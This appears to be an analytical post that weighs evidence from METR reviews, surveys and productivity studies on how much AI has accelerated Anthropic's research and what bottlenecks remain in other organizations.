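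The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

Models released only to staff make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace. The internal models released since Mythos do not fit that pattern.

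METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers also can't check how the evidence narrowed the estimate to that range. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted the information on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. If that is right, some of what the company knows is already in a form that outsiders could use without hiring its staff, and that AI copies could use too.

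### What Anthropic had told the public

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of automating research. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that such automation was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the models it then had. METR (2026) agreed but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answers, and had counted one missing answer as a no.

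In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x in the private version and considered it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2x. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

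### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace exactly doubled, each year would bring one extra year of progress, and AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of that extra year.

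AI may have sped up the work by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50%. The argument is based on the company's incentives, so it would be easier to judge if Anthropic published how much compute it uses for experiments.

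A doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
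- Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of it, the company may need about ten times the labour.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and developers in METR's first trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

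Cotra's tenfold increase means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic would have needed about 46 times as many people to get the same effect with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, and more than 2,000 times as many with Greenblatt and Lifland's lower value of 0.3. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect.

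But the tenfold figure comes from a model, and a smaller increase would have been enough if experiment compute also grew faster than before. We also can't tell from the estimate how much the number of AI copies mattered. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same year, and the public evidence doesn't separate the effect of better copies from that of more copies.

### Whether anything held the company back

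METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR could test for such obstacles.

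Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the result rules out the strictest views about compute, under which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. Compute could still become a limit once there is much more labour, which Davidson considers the more plausible version of the argument. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, which a company with a fixed supply of chips could not train.

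Davidson's inference assumes that growth in labour sped up but growth in compute did not. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck partly by adding chips. Anthropic's case would then be weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of hardware stays fixed.

People still did much of the research. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon do so.

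### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. One result is that its contributors each added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out in July 2026 what this means for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and the simplest version of the calculation assumes that AI does not speed up the rest:

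- U = M^β

M is the factor by which code increased, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the factor by which research per person increased. If β is a half, eight times as much code means about 2.83 times as much research per person (8^0.5).

The assumptions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. Kwa set β at a half because that was roughly the median value people considered reasonable when asked. The result depends heavily on this choice, since the formula would give 1.9 times as much research if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 times as much if they had spent 70%.

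The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can easily code five experiments may spend less time deciding which one is best. Suppose instead that each piece of code is useful only with a fixed amount of thinking, writing and discussion. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who used to code for half the week could then do only twice as much of the other work, so research and the amount of useful code would at most double.

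Kwa rules out this extreme case because code output more than doubled, rising eightfold. For cases in between, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other work.

| σ | Increase in code written per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
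| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes because every row has the same eightfold increase in code written. If coding became 23 times as fast, people must have moved much of their time to other work, since they wrote only eight times as much code. If it became only 4.8 times as fast, they must have spent more time on code because it was worth more to them.

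This reasoning depends on researchers writing code only when it is the best use of their time. They may also write it because AI has made it easy or fun. In that case, code output could rise eightfold even if research had at most doubled, and the extreme case would be possible again. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as code that redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

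AI also tends to use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If this has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, the real increase is 4.4 times, and people get about twice as much research done. Kwa's best guess, after considering these problems, is about 2.5 times.

More research per person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, because experiments still need compute. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research progress scales with labour to the power 0.55, so 2.83 times the labour makes progress 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that its acceleration was well short of double.

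Anthropic also said in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment," so people still supplied most of the judgment at that time. A reader commenting on Kwa's note described a similar pattern in product development, saying that AI made it cheaper and quicker to test ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

### Where the work piles up at other organizations

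Ordinary companies also get much more code from AI, but it is less clear that their products are better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

The stable share of changes that were reversed is reassuring, since careless work would probably have raised it. But the developers knew their employer wanted twice the output, and they could have reached the target partly by splitting large changes into small ones. A useless change can also go unreversed if it causes no problems.

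As the study's title suggests, code review becomes a constraint when writing code speeds up. If each review takes as long as before, twice as many changes take twice as many hours to review. Experienced developers are often the best reviewers because they know why the old code looks the way it does. A company that adds AI coders may therefore depend on its institutional knowledge more than before, at least until AI can review the code as well.

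MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that measured AI's effect on coding, software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Developers may have put more into each release, but if users had found the products much better, we would expect more downloads.

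We can compare this with Kwa's formula by treating releases as the final output. If 2.8 times as much code leads to 1.3 times as many releases, the exponent is about 0.25, half of what Kwa assumes. Eight times as much code would then give about 1.7 times the output. The comparison is rough, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase the researchers found (180%), and a release is a very different product from a research result.

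After code is written, a company still has to decide which features are worth having, test whether they work together and fix what fails before release. Customers then have to want the product. Faster coding does little for any of these steps, and running more AI copies doesn't make customers decide sooner.

Scientists have a similar problem with testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

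Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Scientists can choose the best ideas from a longer list, so a growing backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down. But choosing well takes judgement, and saving time on reading or writing doesn't provide more laboratory equipment. The survey's findings are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody measured how many discoveries resulted. Two of the survey's three sponsors belong to a company that sells AI.

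Anthropic seems to have had less trouble with such bottlenecks, probably because an AI company can test many of its ideas on its own chips. METR's result may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI would speed up a drug company.

### Adding to an organization or replacing it

None of these organizations had replaced its staff with AI. The 802 developers still worked for their firm, the scientists still had their colleagues and laboratories, and Anthropic kept its researchers and hired more. In each case, people who knew what the organization had already tried were using the AI and could correct its mistakes.

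A simple equation shows why this matters for the question about copies. Suppose that a company's progress depends on its institutional knowledge as well as on labour and compute:

- Progress = K × F(labour, compute)

K is the institutional knowledge, and F is whatever rule combines the other two. The speed-up is progress after AI divided by progress before it. If K is the same both times, it cancels out, so the result does not depend on the size of K. A company that became twice as fast with AI and then lost half of K by dismissing its staff would return to its original speed. Knowledge is not really a single number that multiplies everything else, but even in a more realistic model, the comparison would not measure how much progress depends on knowledge.

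The Anthropic result is evidence against the idea that tacit knowledge keeps AI from being useful in research. If METR's estimate is right, AI helped a great deal within about a year, in a field where much of the know-how is private and recent. People probably supplied some of the knowledge the models lacked by choosing the tasks and explaining them.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company can replace its AI workers often without much harm. It introduced several new models during the period, and progress sped up even though each model started without its predecessors' unrecorded lessons. But the researchers who remembered those lessons stayed, and they could pass them on to each new model.

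A direct test would also remove the original team. A company could give AI copies an ongoing research project and all its files, but not let them ask the team anything. It could then compare their progress with that of copies that still had the original team's help on a similar project.
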